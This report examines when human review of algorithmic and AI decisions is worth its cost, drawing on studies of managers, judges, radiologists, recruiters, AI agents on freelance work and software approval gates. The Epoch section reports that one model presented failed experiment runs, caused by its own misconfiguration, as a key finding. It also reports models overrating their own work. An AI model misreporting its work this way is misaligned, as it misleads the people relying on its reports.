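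If managers made exceptions only when they had information the test did not capture, those who made more exceptions should have done better. The pattern therefore suggests that many exceptions came from bias or misplaced confidence. This does not mean a firm should ban exceptions, because the comparison between managers would look much the same if each manager's first few exceptions were excellent and only the later ones were poor.

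The value of individual exceptions can be estimated more directly from cases where a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant and hired that person in a later month. Green applicants hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overruling the test seems to have reduced tenure most when the manager chose someone from the red group, the lowest-rated.

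The data record who started work but not who got an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. This could exaggerate the result, but it held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no better among the hires of managers who made many exceptions.

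### Overrides at the wrong time, and no decision at all

Some of the harm from human discretion may come from managers using it in the wrong places, rather than from bad judgment about a particular case. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on software that recommends when store managers should reorder stock and how much, found that managers delayed recommended orders, placed orders the software had not recommended, and increased the quantities when they did follow its recommendations.

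The managers followed the software least when demand was steady and they felt able to handle the ordering themselves, even though its forecasts were most accurate then. When demand was erratic and their own knowledge would have been most useful, they deferred to it. The researchers call this a "compliance trap". It is a problem for firms that rely on staff to judge when to override the software.

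Hotel managers have a different problem in that they rarely get round to changing prices. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022 draft) studied nine European hotels that subscribed to a price-recommendation service. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about four times as often as the actual price, which managers updated roughly once a month. When they did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time.

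The slow response also seems to distort the advice. According to the researchers' model, the service exaggerates its recommendations to get the hotel to act. If the best price has risen by 10%, it recommends a rise of about 12%. The managers expect this and partly discount the recommendation.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm set prices directly would cut the profit lost to wrong prices by 8% to 35%. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and the rest from removing the exaggeration and saving the managers' attention. Most of the gain therefore falls under d, the cost of delay in the formula for the value of review, which is easy to overlook when debating who makes better decisions.

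No hotel tried this, so the estimate comes from a simulation and depends on the model's assumptions about what managers know and what their time is worth. Still, the study found that managers could get very precise information about local demand but seldom did. That information doesn't help the firm if managers are too busy to use it, and at small family-run hotels, pricing is only one of many jobs.

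### Telling good overrides from bad ones in advance

The average effect of overrides depends on how often people know something useful, which varies a lot between businesses. Fashion changes faster than car parts, which may be why Zalando's managers did better on average than the parts retailer's buyers. A firm that relies on another firm's average will probably misjudge the effect of its own overrides. The finding that firms can often predict which overrides will help seems to apply more widely.

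Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) found something similar in sales. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, they modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer using that person's past prices, then showed the salesperson the model's price while they were preparing a quote. Profit on those quotes rose by 11%. The model learned only from the salesperson's own prices, so the gain came from pricing more consistently from day to day. Their calculations suggest that the model's prices would be more profitable for most quotes, while salespeople would do better on unusual or complex ones.

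That last finding seems to conflict with the American car-loan experiment, where underwriters did worst on complex loans. Complexity alone is probably a poor guide to where people are useful. An unusual aluminium order may involve facts that the customer has told only the salesperson, whereas a complex car loan may just have more numbers to weigh. The underwriters' commission also gave them an incentive to make worse decisions.

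Evidence from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses provides some support for this reading. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an observational study, finds that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they used soft information, which is hard to put into numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Slides for the study show that people made all the decisions until 2020, the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers then returned to decide with the AI's advice.

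A firm can sometimes block one predictable mistake and let people keep the rest of their discretion. When a supermarket runs out of yoghurt, its records show low sales even though customers wanted more. A manager who reads those figures as low demand orders less and runs out again. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that blocking only the order reductions prone to this error would prevent many of these shortages with a reasonable amount of extra stock.

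In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate decisions when the lender encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations than when it encouraged them to accept the recommendations automatically. Loan officers were in charge in both groups, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing them. The result suggests that trials of human overrides partly measure the effect of the instructions staff receive about using them.

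Zalando's approach is the most practical of these. Its ranking used forecasts the company already had, and it separated overrides worth keeping from those that were useless or harmful. A filter like this lowers f in the formula (the share of good machine decisions that people spoil) while keeping most of q (the share of errors they fix). It saves managers little time, because they still have to look at the products and propose prices before the firm can filter them.

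A permanent filter might also work less well than a secret two-week one. Managers who learn that software is rejecting half of their decisions may stop looking for good ones, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion can demoralise people. Managers can also be slow to adjust when they gain discretion. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports an experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave its store managers the right to set prices, and they took two months to start using it.

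The car-parts study suggests that the retailer could have buyers choose which products to carry at all and let the software decide which stores get them, instead of letting buyers veto the software's choices store by store. George Mason University describes this as a possible next step. Decisions would still draw on what buyers hear from suppliers, but buyers would have far fewer choices to make, and nobody would need to review the software's allocation for each store.

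## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Few firms have measured how overrides affect profit. Many more experiments have measured how overrides affect accuracy, which depends on how many errors people correct (q in the formula) and how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones (f). On average, people do better with AI than without it, but when the AI performs better than people do on their own, they usually make its results worse.

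### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The experiments produced 370 results in many different units, so the researchers converted them to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

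The second figure compares the combination with whichever did better alone, which was sometimes the human, so it does not show that reviewers make machines worse. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better than people. Where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 and the AI alone by more.

In one experiment reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, human involvement lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so removing them would have raised accuracy by four percentage points. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so removing them would have lowered accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good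 at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The type of task mattered too. On decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better performer by 0.27. On creative tasks such as writing, it did better by 0.19, although with only 34 results that gain could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again trailed the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

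Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular firm. The analyses also measure performance without accounting for how much each error costs. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few extremely expensive errors may be worth keeping even when the AI is more accurate on average.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's prediction

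Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what goes wrong when experts use AI advice by asking 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. With the X-rays, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer because many of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test.

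The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

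The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Somebody who weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it. The researchers explain the harm with a model of how people update their beliefs, which in simplified form is:

**odds after seeing the AI = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b**

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own reading both came partly from the same X-ray. A radiologist who used the AI perfectly would count only what its prediction added to their own reading.

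Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 5%, and an AI predicts 40%. If the AI's prediction is independent evidence, it multiplies the radiologist's odds by six and raises the estimate to 24%. But if the prediction mostly reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed, it might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives 7%. In that case, a radiologist who gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) but still treats it as independent would reach 11%, which is too high.

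The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction. Offering some participants a chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so a firm probably can't fix the problem just by paying for accuracy. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and a stronger one would leave radiologists with less to add.

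### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 pretrial release decisions made by 62 judges in a large American city from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention, but the judges made the final decision. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

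A judge may override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. To separate this preference from skill at predicting risk, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the records of judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

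The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from private information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Unrelated events also swayed the weaker judges. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER,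 2024).

A firm that wants to let only its best reviewers override the machine may struggle to identify them. The best judges had about as much experience as the rest, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate the share of good judges but could not reliably identify them.

The 90% figure does not apply directly to firms. The law gives these judges one measurable aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. An employee, by contrast, may override a machine to keep a valuable customer or avoid a lawsuit, and a comparison of prediction accuracy would count some of those sensible overrides as mistakes. A loan officer can also phone the applicant, whereas the judges had little chance to learn anything new. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which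 lasted under five minutes and rarely included questions.

Judges also face unusual pressures. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright studied bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations, and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. That motive probably does apply in firms, where an employee who follows the software has an excuse when things go wrong.

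### Why attention fades

The radiologists and judges had to decide every case. Many business reviewers only have to approve what the machine has already done, which makes it easier to stop paying attention.

Suppose someone reviews 100 decisions a day from a machine with a 2% error rate. On an average day, 98 of those checks change nothing. The reviewer gets used to approving, and approving without reading feels just as safe because a missed error may not come to light for months, if ever. If the error rate then falls to 0.5%, careful reading takes as much effort as before but finds a quarter as many errors, or about one every two days.

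In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either accept the machine's advice without effort or work to find the right answer. If avoiding that work matters a tenth as much to the recruiter as getting the right answer, the work is worthwhile only when the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter therefore checks a recommendation that is 80% likely to be right and accepts one that is 95% likely to be right. Checking always finds the right answer in the model, so the first decision ends up correct and the second has a 5% chance of being wrong. A more precise machine gives more recommendations that the recruiter accepts unchecked, so it can make the final decisions less accurate.

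The problem is worse for a firm because the reviewer does the checking, while the firm pays for most of the errors. If a missed error costs the firm $400 and the reviewer almost nothing, the reviewer will stop checking long before the firm would want.

Some evidence of habitual approval comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of routine permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so even careful reviewers could approve nearly all of them. But in a comparison by Anthropic, which sells the agent, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous actions, while an automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the invented example, review loses money at catch rates that low.

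### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a role that required strong maths skills. The applications were based on real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's maths ability. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period.

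| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| **Weaker AI** | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| **Better AI** | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| **Perfect AI** | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap in accuracy between recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the better one could easily be chance. The gap is clearer on a second measure that also counts how confident recruiters were, but even there the gap only just reaches statistical significance.

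The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the better one. But those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, and "falling asleep" may be too strong a description of what happened with the better one.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so the recruiters using it lowered its score by about 11 points. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions gave the better AI a higher accuracy figure but also described it in more positive words, so the wording may have influenced the recruiters.

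The recruiters with the perfect AI knew that its advice was almost always right, but they still went against it often enough to get 15% of applications wrong. Since the AI made no errors for them to correct, that 15% is a direct estimate of f. If f were 15% in the invented example, spoiled decisions would cost the firm $14.70 per decision reviewed, while catching all the machine's errors would save only $8.

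These recruiters changed too many of the machine's decisions, whereas Anthropic's testers approved too many. The difference may come from their tasks. The recruiters gave their own verdict on every applicant, which invites disagreement, while the testers answered requests for permission, where yes was the easy answer. A firm that redesigns its approval screen to require more independent judgment may catch more errors but also overturn more good decisions.

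### Conditions under which review worked better

In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI compared more favourably with the better of the human or AI alone when they divided the work to some degree. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. Neither analysis shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that divided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

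Combining the human's and the machine's opinions with a formula can also help. In the radiology study, the AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A formula that combined its prediction with the reading of a radiologist who hadn't seen it scored 0.88. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result from more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because their errors were different and partly cancelled out. Combining opinions saves no labour, since people still have to judge each case, and they might exaggerate their opinions if they know a formula will adjust them.

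People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, more consequential checks to make. Anthropic's users reject 3% of routine permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. One decision about a plan can affect hours of work, and a person can see what is at stake. Some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind or personal taste, so the 39% figure doesn't measure errors caught. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

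Reviewers also need time and useful information to consider. The recruiters with the weaker AI took 50% longer than those working alone, but were only three points more accurate and did no better than the AI by itself. The radiologists improved when they got the clinical history. If reviewers see only the data the machine has already used, extra time will probably help little. The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

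Feedback plausibly helps reviewers catch machine errors, but this is poorly tested. Bail judges never learn how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Dell'Acqua told recruiters whether they were right on each of their first 12 applications, but every group got this feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it helped. A firm can create its own feedback by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue, including some where the machine is wrong. Reviewers then find out what they missed, and the firm can estimate q and f for its own staff.

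## How much unreviewed AI work meets a human standard

The value of a reviewer also depends on how often the machine is wrong, the p in the formula. Dell'Acqua knew each job applicant's real maths ability, so an AI's mistakes were easy to count. A marketing video or software has no single right answer, so researchers give an AI real assignments, have qualified people judge the results, and estimate p from the acceptance rate.

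The best AI agent now produces passing work on about two in five freelance projects, but no model has done so on any of the tasks that one research group based on its own work.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects already completed by professionals, most of them freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished version. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000.

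For each project, three judges separately compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's, and a "reasonable client" must be willing to accept it as the commissioned work.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects, or about six, to a human standard. These were small jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects.

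Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, with some work counted in more than one category. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A firm could catch a short video or an empty file with a simple automatic check. The firm would probably need a person to notice that a house looks different from one drawing to the next, or that a voice-over sounds robotic.

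The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, so this is weaker evidence of a clear standard than it seems. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The table adds later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026.

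| AI | Projects passed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Manus** | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| **GPT-5.5** | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 41.3% | Anthropic |

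Some of the rise came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A firm benefits from that as much as from a better model. But even with a 41.3% success rate, a firm that delivered every project unreviewed would deliver substandard work more than half the time.

The rate also varies a lot by type of work. In 2025 the successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts. A firm that designs logos should expect a different rate from one that draws floor plans. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

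AI models did far better in 2025 on OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from tasks that many professions share. Mazeika and colleagues describe the models as nearly matching humans on it, for tasks such as writing, web search and administration. Models of the same generation failed more than 97% of the freelance projects. The size of the assignments probably explains much of the difference, since the freelance projects took people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier comparable tests.

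GDPval covers fields of work selected by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their own rival test covers chip design, finance, law and similar work. Neither test's average score is much use to a firm whose tasks are unusual.

### A research group's own work

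Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against a list of what it expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

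In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the employee standard on any task.

AI work can score 82% on average and still have an acceptance rate of zero, because one serious fault is enough to make a piece of work unacceptable. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI has an 82% chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. With 20 requirements, that falls to about 2%. Real faults tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a manager would be badly wrong to conclude from an 82% average that four in five reports are ready to send.

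Some of the faults were hard to see. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which someone who checked only the write-up might have believed.

In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. A firm replacing human reviewers with an AI reviewer would have to check it for the same bias.

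The zero partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues say they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will make AI look less useful than it is.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are a cheap substitute for some human review of software. They run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. If code that passes is nearly always good enough, a firm loses little by accepting it without having a person read it.

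METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI work meets a human standard using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

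The maintainers accepted 68% of the changes written by humans. METR therefore scaled up the AI results, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automated tests did. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to add to the project.

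Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke something else. Maintainers rejected others for code quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A bug can upset customers the same day, while untidy code mostly makes later changes slower and more expensive.

This affects L, the average loss from one error, as well as p. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many failures moved from the most serious group, code that failed the tests, to the least serious, code that worked but was badly written. A firm tracking only its acceptance rate would have missed that improvement.

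Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR thinks personal judgment plays a part in whether a nearly acceptable change is approved. If so, reviewers will also reject some AI work that was fine, and the firm will pay to have it redone. That cost belongs under f and G in the formula.

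Each AI had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their code after a reviewer comments, so METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. But a single attempt without a reviewer's comments is close to the right test for full automation.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. But the jobs were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks. The maintainers also agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

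Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that a test written to confirm one particular change may reject a different solution that works just as well. In its sample, METR found only one problem out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests.

### Whether the standard fits the customer

An acceptance test can be stricter than a firm needs. Judges in the Remote Labor Index marked down web games that worked but had amateurish graphics. A firm that wants a rough prototype for a meeting might accept such a game, especially at a tenth of the price. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, though not of an employee. An organisation that would have hired a contractor could count that as a pass.

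The test can also be too lenient. The freelance judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each piece of AI work, with a limit of 20 minutes, although the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. They could see that a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch, but they would be less likely to find an error that only a builder would run into months later. The client would bear the cost of that error even though the work had passed.

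A firm can avoid some of these problems by testing the AI on past assignments and having the people who normally sign off the work judge the results. The judges should not know which pieces came from the AI, and the sample should include some human work, as METR's did. If they also reject a third of the human work, the AI's rejection rate may partly reflect how strict the firm's standard is.

### When finding and redoing failures costs more than the saving

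Suppose a firm pays an analyst $100 to write a report. An AI can write one for $5, and 80% of its reports are acceptable. Switching to the AI appears to save $9,500 on 100 reports.

The firm doesn't know which 20 reports are bad. If tracing the figures and sources takes $80 of somebody's time per report, finding the bad ones costs $8,000. Having an analyst rewrite them costs another $2,000. The firm has spent $10,000 to save $9,500, even though four out of five reports were fine. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the checker misses nothing and that analysts' own reports are always acceptable.)

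If redoing a failed piece costs as much as doing it by hand from the start, trying the AI first and checking everything pays when

**acceptance rate > (cost of running the AI + cost of checking) ÷ cost of doing the work by hand**

For these reports the threshold is 85%, just above the AI's 80%. If a check cost $20 instead of $80, the threshold would be 25%, and the firm would save $5,500 on the 100 reports.

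The firm could also send out every report unchecked. This is cheaper than having analysts write them if a bad report costs less than $475 on average, because the 20 bad reports would then cost less than the $9,500 saved. At $80 per check, reviewing every AI report always costs more than having analysts write the reports, so the firm should keep its analysts if a bad report costs more than $475 on average.

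By the same rule, using an agent looks more worthwhile for a typical freelance project. At Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, an agent that reads a million tokens (pieces of words) and writes 300,000 costs $20. Paying someone $50 an hour to check the work for 11.4 minutes adds about $10. If the project costs $200 by hand, the break-even success rate is 15%. Manus's success rate was well below that in 2025, and Fable 5.2's is well above it. Including the cost of having a freelancer redo the failures, a project would cost about $147 on average with Fable 5.2, roughly a quarter less than by hand.

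That saving depends on checking the work quickly. The judges could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, but a firm buying new work would not have one. If a proper check took two hours, the threshold would rise to 60% and Fable 5.2 would not meet it. The larger projects also seem harder for AI, judging by the small jobs that Manus completed, so a firm should calculate the saving separately for each kind of work.

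Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with what they call "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of the projects if each is done by the cheapest acceptable method. It includes the cost of the AI for projects where the AI succeeded and the cost of the human for the rest, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of telling good work from bad. A firm would save that much only if it knew in advance which projects the AI could do.

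Acceptance rates go out of date within months. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on more than twice as many freelance projects as its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The threshold usually changes more slowly because it depends largely on labor costs and how long a check takes. A firm can work out the threshold for each task and test each new model against it. The first tasks to meet it will often be ones like Epoch's basic charts, where a person can quickly tell whether the result is usable.

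## What studies of software teams say about approval gates

Some software companies send each change to a manager or committee before it reaches customers, and the wait for this check can be much longer than the check itself. Surveys find that teams whose changes need approval from outside the team deliver more slowly, and that their changes fail no less often. The researchers who ran the best-known surveys still recommend that a colleague review each change, so their findings are poor evidence for dropping human review altogether.

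### How DORA measures software teams

Most of the evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that grew out of surveys by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim and became part of Google Cloud in 2018. In most years it asks thousands of technology workers how their teams build and release software.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures. Three cover speed: how long a finished change takes to reach customers, how often the team releases changes, and how long it takes to recover from a failed release. The other two cover stability. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

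DORA combines the answers to related survey questions into a single score. It then estimates the average difference in an outcome between two people who have the same traits, environment and processes but differ in one practice, such as how much they use AI. The estimate adjusts only for differences the survey asked about. The answers are self-reported, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the practice or the outcome came first.

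### Approval from outside the team

In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared four arrangements for approving changes to live systems.

| Approval arrangement | Delivery performance |
|---|---|
| **An outside manager or board approves every change** | Lower |
| **Only high-risk changes need approval** | No relation |
| **Colleagues review each other's changes** | Higher |
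| **No approval process** | Higher |

Delivery performance here combines the three measures of speed. Outside approval went with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, and it had no correlation with the change fail rate. Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, quotes the book's verdict that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". (Johnston was writing for Kosli, which sells software that automates these controls.)

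Teams with equal change fail rates may not suffer equal damage, because the rate measures only the share of releases that fail. Suppose one team releases 200 times a year, while another waits for a board's approval and bundles the same work into 20 releases. If 5% of releases fail in both teams, the first has ten failures and the second has one. The second team is better off unless its single failure does more than ten times as much damage as a typical failure in the first. That could happen, since a fault is harder to find in a large release and teams that need outside approval recover more slowly.

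According to DORA's guide to change approval, its 2019 survey again linked outside approval to worse delivery performance and again found no evidence that a more formal process went with fewer failures. The data also supported one explanation for these results, that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier.

The 2019 survey also found better performance where people understood the approval process and were confident they could get changes approved on time. This finding is of limited use because people whose changes usually get through quickly have good reason to be confident.

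DORA (2019) recommends moving approval into the development process, where a colleague reviews each change and automated tests check for faults. It also recommends that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, which is a form of selective review.

### Boards that approve nearly everything

In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published a review of how these firms change their technology. It found that failed changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harmed consumers and the market. Unlike DORA, the FCA had records of individual changes, more than a million of them from 2019, according to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). About 1.6% of changes caused an incident, and 14% of those incidents affected customers, so roughly one change in 450 caused an incident that affected customers.

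Some firms sent major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects them. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how effective the boards were.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is useless, because most changes are fine. Major changes were about twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Suppose that 3% of approved major changes did. If a board sees 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, then 27 of the 900 it approves cause incidents. The board caught 79% of the harmful changes if all 100 it rejected would have caused incidents, but about 10% if it picked the 100 at random. It is impossible to tell which is closer to the truth, because nobody released the rejected changes.

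The boards that rejected nothing stopped no errors directly, although engineers may have prepared more carefully because they knew a board would review their work.

Firms also make too many changes for a committee to read them all. The average firm made 35,000 in 2019, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*, or about 140 per working day. The FCA listed heavy reliance on manual review among the causes of failed changes and found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. But firms with well-established governance also did better, so the findings don't support letting engineers release changes without oversight.

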